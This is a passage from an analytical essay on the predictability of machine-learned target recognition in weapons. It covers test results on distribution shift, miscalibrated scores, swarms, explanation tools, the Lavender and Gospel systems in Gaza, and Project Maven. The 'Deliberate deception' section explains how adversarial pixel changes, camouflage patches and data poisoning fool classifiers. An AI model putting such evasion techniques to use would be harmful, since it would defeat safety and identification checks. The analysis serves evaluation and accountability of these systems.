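More recent work separates such causes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, used images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Many older SAR collections show vehicles in simple surroundings. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger collection showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in more varied scenes.

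Shaya trained a network on about 19,600 of these images, all from two plain scenes of sandstone and bare soil. The network named the vehicle correctly in 96.8% of further images from the same scenes, but in only 22.8% of about 77,800 images from a factory, a town and woodland. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

To find out how much the background mattered, Shaya trained another network on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new ones. The network had learned to identify vehicles from the ground around them, perhaps because each type had stood on slightly different ground when the researchers recorded it.

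A network that received only the square containing the vehicle scored 94.7% in the familiar scenes and 30.8% in the new ones. Removing the surroundings helped by eight points, but most of the drop remained. Part of the reason may be that ground still filled about two-thirds of the square in a typical image.

The size of the drop is more informative than the final score of 22.8%, which should not be read as the accuracy of a weapon. Naming one of 40 civilian models is harder than telling tanks from cars, and confusing two kinds of delivery van would not matter for a munition designed to find tanks. The drop is also unlikely to be specific to one network, because the dataset's developers had obtained between 12.9% and 33.6% with other networks on the same change of scene.

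Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle, which had changed in the Air Force test. With the number of training images held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

Results on camera images vary similarly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier to vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a difference the researchers link to video quality. Each percentage is rough, because there were only 289 images in total and frames from the same video often resemble each other, but a gap of about 40 points is too large to dismiss. A commander who had tested the classifier on either of the first two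 videos would have badly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

Ready-made civilian software also did poorly in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), by Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and several European research institutes and defence companies. The researchers tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames that they had recorded themselves at sites in France and Norway, so no developer could have trained on the frames. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

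The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and avoiding false alarms, but this does not mean it was right 29% of the time. On a stricter version of the measure, which also penalises boxes that fit an object loosely, no detector exceeded 10 for small objects seen from the air. The researchers acknowledge that a loose fit, such as a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel, may hardly matter in combat. They conclude that developers still need military training images. This conclusion is relevant to systems such as the Ukrainian ZIR module, which uses a model trained on open-source data, though the test did not include it.

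### High scores for wrong answers

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the labels scored at 90% are correct. In the Air Force test, a user who trusted the 90% score would have expected 900 correct labels in 1,000 and got about 250.

The earlier rocket formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data contained nothing faster than 1,000 metres per second, and the radar detects something flying level at 2,500 metres per second with an echo of 0.1 square metres. The formula gives *z* = 17.42 and a score above 0.9999999, far higher than the ordinary rocket's 0.95, although the developers had no examples of anything like this object. The score rises with speed because the formula continues the trend from slower objects. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 would not exclude the object.

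A further problem is that many image classifiers produce scores that must add up to one across the labels the developers chose. If the labels are "tank", "truck" and "car", the classifier has to give a combine harvester one of them. The score for "tank" may be high only because the harvester looks even less like a truck or a car.

Shaya tested a network trained on images of 30 vehicle types at viewing angles of both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it identified those ten types correctly only 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other 30. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when none of the types had training images at 60 degrees. The network had apparently learned to treat the steep viewing angle itself as a sign of the 30 types.

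The network was right about 69% of the time on the better-covered types, so a user who checked only those might think it worked reasonably well at that angle. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident but reports no confidence scores to support this.

Misleading scores also make it harder to monitor a system in use. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines ways to estimate a detector's performance from its own outputs, without labelling new data. It finds that one common family of methods tends to overestimate performance after a distribution shift. It proposes instead comparing the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. This could help where only the terrain has changed, but it seems less useful where the mix of traffic has changed too.

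### Deliberate deception

Bad weather changes images at random, but an enemy can look for the changes that do the most harm. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Someone who knows the weights can make each pixel lighter or darker by 2% of the brightness range, whichever lowers the sum. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If *z* was 2.9, it is now 0.9, and the score drops from 0.95 to 0.71. A weapon with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer attack the tank in the image, though a person might see no difference between the two versions. The same method can also raise the score for a bus.

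On a battlefield, an attacker has to fool target recognition with paint, nets or printed patches that still work as the light and angle change, because they cannot adjust the pixels in an enemy's camera one by one. They also may not know the model's weights. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include officials of the US Department of Defense, nevertheless treats inputs altered to fool a model as a serious threat. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy plants misleading examples in the training data. The paper describes these threats in general terms and does not measure how often an attack would succeed against a fielded weapon.

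Weapons that follow written rules are also easy to deceive. A sheet-metal box with a heater inside could satisfy the hot-patch rule, and a radar crew can hide from a Harpy by switching off their transmitter. But an engineer can read the rule and list most of the ways to satisfy or avoid it. For a network, Kapusta and colleagues recommend having testers play the enemy and look for weaknesses, but this reveals only the tricks the testers think of.

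### Opacity and retraining

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a person could understand it but lacks the skill or time, as with a program that has too many connections to trace. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for instance because the numbers inside it match no concept that people have. The work argues that almost all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

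Opacity makes a weapon less predictable because it hides the circumstances in which it will fail. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on an older radar benchmark of ten military vehicles, whose training and test images were taken in similar surroundings. Another network still scored 73.3% after Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle. The 99.1% score did not show that the background alone could produce most of that accuracy. A user who knew this could have taken the obvious precaution of not trusting the network on unfamiliar ground. Researchers first reported this flaw in the benchmark in 2004, so the problem is older than today's networks.

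Retraining can fix one fault in a recognition model and create another. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose image model on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Without special training, the model correctly classified 55.6% of clear images. Retraining only its final layer on military photographs raised this to 84%. But when the researchers covered 30% of each image with small grey dots to imitate snow, accuracy fell to 43.1% for the retrained model and 49.1% for the original. An army that tested the retrained model only on clear images would not have learned that it did worse than the original on obscured ones.

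Retraining the whole model worked better. Accuracy on clear images rose to 93.3%, and the model did about as well as the original or better at every level of simulated snow. The dataset had only about 50 photographs of each vehicle, and the researchers ran each test once. The results show that retraining can involve a hidden trade-off, but not that it always does.

Liezenga and colleagues found a similar trade-off between viewpoints. Retraining one detector on civilian drone footage raised its average precision on images taken from the air from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered it on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9.

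Each retraining reduces the value of earlier tests. *Practical Judgment* points out that if engineers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone finishes a full review.

A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to test, because its weights may change between the test and the attack. Kapusta and colleagues compare this to drift inside the system. After a mistaken strike, investigators might not be able to tell which weights the system was using unless it had recorded them. An army can avoid this problem and still use machine learning by fixing the weights before each mission.

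### Swarms

PAX lists swarms, in which several weapons cooperate, among the developments that make it harder for users to know where and when an attack will happen. Swarms can have this effect without machine learning, because interaction between units can produce behaviour that nobody planned, even if every unit follows rules that people wrote.

Suppose ten drones search for military trucks, each in its own square of land. They follow the same three rules: search your square, dive on anything that matches the profile, and if another drone dives, search the place it struck. The last rule makes sense because military trucks often travel together. One drone mistakes a tractor in a farmyard for a truck and dives. The other nine leave their squares and converge on the farm, where five more vehicles are parked.

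With a false-trigger rate of 2%, a single drone that checked all five vehicles would have about a 10% chance of making another mistake. Nine drones make 45 checks, so the chance rises to about 60% if the checks are independent. A second mistake would keep the remaining drones at the farm longer. The programmers never wrote a rule about farms, and someone who tested one drone at a time would see nothing wrong. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise note that malfunctions can set off a chain of unintended engagements.

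Anyone with the drones' records could explain each movement afterwards, but to predict the movements, the programmers would have had to imagine the farmyard or run simulations until something like it occurred. Simulation would probably expose this fault, but it cannot cover every case, because ten drones with four possible states each have more than a million combinations of states, even before counting their positions.

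Requiring two drones to agree before either attacks can also make a swarm safer. If each mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only 0.04% of the time. But if both drones carry the same machine-learned network, they will often misidentify the same vehicles, so the joint error rate could stay close to 2%. Two drones with different kinds of sensor would be a better check on each other.

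### The case for learned recognition

Defenders of machine learning can accept most of these test results and still dispute that it makes weapons less predictable overall. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, so investigators can rerun the recorded image after an attack in a way they could not with a human gunner. If they remove the background or the shadow and the score changes, they know the removal caused the change.

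Developers can also use tests to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If a classifier makes no false alarms on *n* independent images of civilian vehicles, its true false-alarm rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. With 1,500 images the limit is 0.2%, which in the earlier mine example was low enough to raise the lawful share of strikes on the civilian road from 32% to 83%. But the calculation assumes that the images are a random sample of what the weapon will encounter. A thousand frames of the same parked bus provide little more evidence than one. A test in farmland also gives no limit for rocky ground, as the Air Force program and Shaya's network illustrate. The same restriction applies to tests of rule-based sensors, although engineers can also use the rules to reason about how those sensors will behave.

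Large rule-based programs can also be very hard to understand. Kapusta and colleagues contrast networks with deterministic software and write that testers cannot try all conditions on a network, but testers cannot do this for most large conventional programs either. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion billion combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need over 36,000 years. The main advantage of written rules is that an engineer can follow the path that led to a particular output. The Patriot crews had not seen the rules, so this did not help them at the time.

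The argument that learned models are more accurate is harder to settle. Nobody has found it practical to write reliable rules for recognising 18 kinds of armoured vehicle from any angle, whereas the fully retrained model in the study by van Woerden and colleagues was right 93.3% of the time on clear photographs. An army that refused to use learned models might have to rely on cruder rules that match more civilian objects, as Patriot's broad criteria matched a Tornado. The recent tests described here show that networks do worse in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones, but none compared a network with hand-written rules on the same images, so it is not known whether rules would have done any better.

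A learned classifier may therefore be the safer choice in places like those where it was tested. Its disadvantage is that when conditions change, users may not know that its error rate has risen or how to lower it. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that systems based on machine learning are "far less predictable" than pre-programmed ones. The tests support her claim for recognition in unfamiliar conditions, but not for every learned system. A small learned model that uses a few radar measurements may be easier to predict than a large program of written rules.

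### Explanation tools

Developers have tried to make networks less opaque with tools that show what influenced their output. One common kind produces a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image most strongly associated with a label. In the study by van Woerden and colleagues, the heatmaps were centred on the vehicle in clear images, but when simulated rain covered 20% of the image, part of the colour had already moved to the background.

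A heatmap shows which pixels influenced the model's output, but not why they mattered or what the model will do with the next image. Alblas and colleagues add that someone has to inspect large numbers of heatmaps by hand to find a pattern. They tried to automate the search with a second AI model that groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in a few words. On photographs of dogs, the method found faults that the researchers had deliberately added. On military images, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and they do not consider the method ready to replace human inspection.

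Shaya's experiments with blanked-out images give stronger evidence than a heatmap because they measure what happens when the vehicle or the background is missing. They require only two extra training runs per test. But they can only confirm or rule out a suspicion someone already has, and few people would think to check for everything that might reveal a label.

Wood argues that explanations matter more to designers and troubleshooters than to soldiers. In his view, soldiers need to know when a weapon will work and when it won't, and they can learn this without knowing why. He compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, whose handlers can predict their behaviour without a full explanation of it. He also warns that an explanation may make users trust a system too much.

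He is probably right that few soldiers would have time to study a heatmap during an attack. But a designer who learns from a heatmap that a network depends on the background can give soldiers a simple instruction, such as "do not use outside the terrain in the training data", so they benefit from the heatmap without seeing it. The comparison with animals also works less well for a system that engineers retrain every few weeks, since the handler would in effect get a new animal each time. PAX mentions another option, building models simple enough to interpret from the start, and cites researchers who argue that these can sometimes be as accurate as opaque ones.

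### Formal verification and alarms

Formal verification means proving that a program will behave in a certain way for every input within a stated range. Suppose the developers of the small rocket classifier want to prove that it will never fire at an airliner in normal flight, which moves at less than 400 metres per second and descends at less than 10 degrees. The weights for speed and angle are positive and the weight for the echo is negative, so *z* can't exceed 0.9 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 − 5 = −0.8. The score therefore stays below 0.32, well below the firing threshold of 0.9. This proof covers every airliner in that range, including those that no one tested, as long as the radar measures it correctly.

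Engineers can calculate similar limits for a neural network, but the limits tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to be useful. A more basic obstacle is that someone must first state the property in terms of the inputs. This is easy for "slower than 400 metres per second" but not for "every image of a bus", because nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values show a bus. Kapusta and colleagues write that typically no formal theory guarantees how modern models behave. Verification is therefore most useful for narrow properties and for the conventional software around a network, such as a rule that blocks any attack outside a set area.

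Another remedy is to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. The weapon could then hold its attack or refer the decision to a person. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a way of doing this on radar images of vehicles. The method compares the numbers that a new image produces inside the network with those that the training images produced, and flags the image if they are too far apart.

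The study set the measure to flag about 1% of images like those in training. On another set of 1,345 images, it flagged between about 45% and 94%, depending on which of four networks the researchers used. Yet the study's networks classified that set very well on average. An alarm like this would have stopped a large share of correct decisions, and two weapons of the same type could have behaved quite differently. It would err on the side of caution, but an army might soon switch off an alarm that kept sounding needlessly.

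Shaya suggests a simpler check for viewing angles. The radar's angle is always known, so software can calculate how far it is from the nearest angle in the training data for each vehicle type, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check requires only a written rule, and anyone can understand why it triggered. It works for changes that the system can measure directly, such as angle or time of day, but would not detect new camouflage.

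### Limits on use

People can limit where, when and against what a weapon may attack without understanding its neural network. Blanchard and colleagues list geographical limits, time limits and remote deactivation among the possible safeguards. They also point out that a system's hardware and software limit how unpredictable it can be. For example, a munition with one warhead and half an hour of battery life can make at most one mistaken strike, whatever scores its network produces.

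Such limits are less effective after a distribution shift, though. The fence in the mine example kept out nine in ten of the other objects and raised the lawful share of strikes to 83%. In the new terrain, the same fence would raise that share from 3% to only 26%. To reach 83% there, it would have to keep out more than 99% of the other objects.

A better approach is to confine the weapon to conditions where its error rates are known. This is difficult in practice because conditions can change inside the permitted area, for example when snow falls or the enemy brings in new decoys. Where a person reviews the output, common sense may catch the resulting errors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, US Air Force official Cropsey says operators using AI for narrow tasks still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. Nobody sees an autonomous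 weapon's result before the attack, so the check has to come earlier.

An army could estimate the classifier's local error rate by running it on recent reconnaissance images of the area and having people label a few hundred of the objects. If the classifier labeled 60 of 300 civilian vehicles as targets, the local false-alarm rate would be about 20%, give or take five percentage points. That would show that the 2% rate from the original test no longer held, even if no one could explain why. The check would take hours, and analysts would have to repeat it after every retraining or major change in the weather. It would also require images from the weapon's own kind of sensor, taken at similar angles, which an army may not have for territory that the enemy controls.

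## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly ran a similar check on Lavender, a program that identifies people as suspected militants. They manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), they found the program was right about 90% of the time, and the army then let officers act on its other results without repeating the manual check. This account comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject most of it.

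### What the two systems do

The officers say Lavender rates almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers supplied data on known members, and the program learned which characteristics set them apart. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

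The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, is the military's fullest account of both tools. It describes the Gospel as combining data from separate datasets and suggesting objects that an analyst should examine for a military connection.

Neither Lavender nor the Gospel is an autonomous weapon while a person approves each strike, and the Lieber Institute classes Lavender as decision support. Their users also face a different uncertainty. Someone who launches a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, or where, whereas an officer working from Lavender's list knows the target's name and house before the strike but may not know whether the person is a militant.

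### From data to strike

The officers describe these steps for suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the war:

| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learned the traits of known members | Chose whose records to use as examples |
| Rating | Scored nearly every resident | Set the score that made someone a target |
| Checking | Nothing reported | Confirmed that the target was male |
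| Locating | Tracked marked people and sent an alert when they came home | Decided whom to track |
| Estimating harm | Calculated how many civilians were in the house | Compared the number with a fixed limit |
| Striking | Nothing reported | Chose the bomb, authorised the strike and carried it out |

People therefore made decisions at every step, but few of those decisions involved checking whether Lavender was right about a particular person. One source who worked with the data science team said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such examples will tend to mark other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

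The check on the target's sex rested on the assumption that the armed groups' military wings include no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could not detect cases where Lavender had marked the wrong man. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said this often happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

The tracking software, including a version called "Where's Daddy?", also depended on linking people to phones and homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined whether phone location data alone is accurate enough for targeted strikes, and criticised the tools for relying on faulty data. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real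 time.

In earlier wars the army had reserved this kind of strike for senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior commander, find his home and establish when he was there. According to sources in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), a legal adviser then signed off on the decision.

### The military's account

The IDF says it is completely false that these tools select targets by themselves. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence on members of armed groups, and says that a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target. Under its procedures, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm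 of that attack. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support part of this. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that they describe the tools as a "very preliminary" part of the process and say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the recommendations in a "target room".

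The two accounts differ partly because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did over a few weeks. Both could be accurate if staff had ignored the rules. But the officers say the army itself approved the shortcut, which directly contradicts the IDF's insistence that an analyst must always verify a target. The approval logs from those weeks could show which account is true of October 2023, but the rules now in force cannot.

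### Which figures have other support

The Guardian's report adds little confirmation, because it relies on the same six officers for everything about Lavender. The Washington Post had three sources who said Lavender scored people, although some of them may also have spoken to +972 Magazine. Better evidence comes from a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built Lavender. He described a machine that learned from lists of known militants and rated how similar other people were to them, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He did not name Lavender in the quoted remarks, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial that the military uses AI to predict who is a militant.

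+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes an interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day during the 2021 operation. He valued the division highly, so he may have picked flattering numbers.

The evidence is strongest for the policy on civilian casualties. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation by several reporters, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to The Forward, the army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had followed the law.

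| Reported figure | Who reported it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked at the peak | Four of the six anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
| 90% right in a sample | Anonymous officers | Denies using AI to identify militants |
| 20 seconds for each approval | One anonymous officer, B. | Says an analyst must examine each target independently |
| 100 targets a day, against 50 a year | Kochavi, by name | Says the Gospel helps produce targets quickly |
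| 15 or 20 civilians allowed per junior militant | Two of the officers, and the Times for the limit of 20 | Accepts that the rules changed, but says it assesses each strike individually |

### What "90% accurate" means

If 10% of 37,000 people were marked in error, that is 3,700 people. With a sample of 300, chance alone would shift the result by only three or four percentage points either way, so sample size is not the main problem with this estimate.

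The threshold matters more, because each reduction adds people who look less like known militants. A sample drawn at one threshold is therefore weak evidence about the people added by a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower score. He also said that the number of people marked peaked at 37,000, and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

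The total of 37,000 is itself a reason to doubt that 90% of those marked were militants. At that rate, Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300 people. According to the Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Even if Lavender had found all of them, at least 3,300 of those it marked correctly would have had to belong to Islamic Jihad. That is possible, but it would be remarkable for a classifier to miss almost nobody. It seems more likely that fewer than 90% were militants at the peak, or that "militant" had come to include people outside the military wing. +972 Magazine describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas", which a civil servant might have without being a lawful target.

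Conditions also changed after the test, as people fled their homes and phones changed hands. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, adds that nothing indicates the army had a way to correct the model while using it.

### Review time per target

When output rises and the number of reviewers does not, the time available for each target falls in proportion:

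time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) / number of targets

If ten reviewers each worked ten hours a day, they would have 100 hours a day for review. At Kochavi's old rate of 50 targets a year, they could spend 730 hours on each target. At 100 targets a day they could spend one hour on each, and at 1,000 a day, six minutes. The time per target would fall to 20 seconds only at 18,000 targets a day.

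The reported figures for Lavender are nowhere near that. B. said he did "dozens" of 20-second checks a day, and 60 of them would take 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but on these figures, a lack of time doesn't explain why the checks were short.

Kochavi said that the targeting division included hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 370 people had each worked ten hours a day, they could have given all 37,000 names an hour each in ten days. Repeating the old procedure for everyone, at an assumed 40 hours per person, would have taken them 400 days. The army therefore lacked the staff for full investigations, but that doesn't explain why it settled on 20 seconds and a check of the target's sex. Another officer's explanation was that a junior militant did not merit the manpower and time.

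### Software and targeting policy

The timing helps to separate the effect of Lavender from that of policy. The army raised the limit on civilian casualties within hours of the Hamas attack and approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks later. In the first five days of the war it struck 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day, and it classed half of them as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Over the first 35 days it struck 15,000, or about 429 a day. The bombing was therefore at least as intense before officers could rely on Lavender as afterwards. The Gospel was already in service, so it could have contributed to the intensity of the early bombing.

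A hypothetical calculation shows how much the casualty limit could matter. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses and kills everyone inside, one marked man and ten civilians in each. One officer used the figure of ten to illustrate a typical case. If Lavender marked 900 of the men correctly, the strikes kill 10,100 civilians, including the 100 men marked in error. Perfect identification would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 1,100 of these civilians. A limit of five civilians per strike would have ruled out all 1,000 strikes. B. recalled that when the limit fell to five for a time, it became very difficult to attack, because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

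Other choices had a similar effect. The army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, preferred to strike them at home, and used unguided bombs on junior members to save expensive munitions. According to Country News, the Times also found that the military had removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. Experts in law and AI warfare told +972 Magazine that the killing resulted from concerted human decisions.

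But targeting junior members required a list of them, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. A shortage of targets had also limited earlier bombing campaigns. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the army had set up its targeting directorate to overcome this shortage. The software's main effect was probably to let a permissive policy continue for longer and reach more people.

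It is unclear how much longer this continued, because the officers disagree. One said that mass strikes on junior militants stopped after a week or two, which would be very soon after Lavender's lists were approved. Another said that the army extended the tracking to everyone on those lists some weeks into the war. The figure of 37,000 also doesn't show how many people the army attacked because Lavender had marked them.

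The IDF told the Washington Post, in a statement that the NZ Herald reprinted, that the tools have, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate. The tools could do so if analysts used the time they saved to examine each case more closely, but the officers say the army used it to approve more targets.

### Could it have happened without machine learning?

Israel had already bombed Gaza quickly before it set up an AI-based targeting centre in 2019. It struck about 155 targets a day in 2008 and 188 a day in 2012, compared with 136 a day in 2021, when the centre was operating. In 2008 and 2012, though, it could use files that analysts had compiled in advance.

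Ordinary software could also have produced a long list of names. For example, an analyst could write a database query to find every man who shares two WhatsApp groups with known militants and has changed his phone twice in a year. The query might return thousands of people within minutes, and officers under pressure could approve each one in 20 seconds. The Patriot crews trusted a label from rule-based software in much the same way.

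A reviewer of a query with two conditions could see both and might notice that the groups belonged to the man's extended family. A rating of 85 from hundreds of learned features gives him no such starting point, although a well-designed display could show which features counted most. But the query might well mark more civilians than Lavender did. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same population.

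The 90% figure also seems to have made haste easier to justify. B. said that officers checked the results at first but stopped once the system had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. This resembles automation bias, but the officers also say that the army told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, so some officers may have skipped checks because they were instructed to, without any bias towards the machine.

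## Project Maven from Somalia to Iran

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from one war and six anonymous officers. The American Project Maven has a longer record. It began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video, and by the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders were using its successor to draw up target lists. Like Lavender, Maven is a decision-support system, so its effects depend heavily on what people do with its output.

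### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon set up Maven to find vehicles and people in drone video because its drones were recording more than analysts could watch. Engineers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that US forces introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it.

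The early models detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%, according to Manson's book as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Later tests of image recognition also found that performance dropped in unfamiliar conditions. The models may have done better in Somalia, since their training footage came from there.

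The 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria, shows how a detection can lead to a strike. Most American sensors were watching his compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

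Even if Barakat is right, the software was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle where it reported one. People then had to judge during a raid whether the vehicle was a threat, which they might never have had to do without Maven.

Palantir's Maven Smart System later showed such detections and other intelligence on a single screen. It now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, says that Anthropic's language model Claude provided "an additional reasoning layer" within the system. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense announced that the system would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the military's budget.

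### What Maven automates

The first step is detection, which relies on learned image recognition like that in the Ukrainian drone modules.

The software must then fuse the data by working out which records refer to the same thing. A vehicle in a satellite image, a radio signal from the same field and a two-year-old report about a nearby garage may all concern one missile launcher, or three different objects. Fusion can expose a mistake if the records disagree, but the combined entry can also repeat an error from any of them. It also leaves out data held in systems that Maven cannot access.

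Ranking puts the candidates in order of their value to the operation. If the commander wants to stop Iran's navy from closing a strait, a naval headquarters moves up the list and an army depot moves down. The order depends on each building's classification in the record, so a wrong classification can give a harmless building a high rank.

Next, the software matches weapons to targets. For example, a commander might want to destroy a concrete bunker within 40 minutes. A drone could arrive in 10 minutes, but its missile is too light. A cruise missile would take 55 minutes. A bomber with a heavy enough bomb could arrive in 30, so the software would recommend the bomber. An engineer could write these conditions by hand, and a planner could check them easily. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, describes Maven as also assembling the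 strike package, the file that combines the target, the weapon and the other details of the attack.

After a strike, software can compare new images with old ones to help estimate the damage, and staff decide whether to attack again. Less is public about how much of this step Maven handled in Iran. Damage assessment can confirm that a missile destroyed the intended building without showing that the building was a lawful target.

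Image recognition needs machine learning, but conventional software can do much of the fusion and nearly all of the weapon matching. A user who sees a ranked target with a recommended weapon may not know which parts came from a learned model, which from a written rule and which from a database entry someone made years ago.

### Which figures measure Maven's effect

The best-known staffing figure comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reported that in exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and about 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the 2003 staff dealt with a real enemy and real civilians, and computers and communications had improved in many other ways by the 2020s. The figure is decent evidence that a small team can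 now process a very large number of targets, but not that Maven alone accounts for a hundredfold reduction in staff.

It also doesn't show how well the team checked each target. Suppose a staff has to handle 1,000 targets in a day and everyone works 12 hours. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours of staff time for each target, while a staff of 20 would have about 14 minutes.

Officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that in the Iran war Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the war, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, also quoted by The Washington Institute, credited AI with getting threat intelligence to aircrews in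 two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. All three statements come from officials, not from published measurements.

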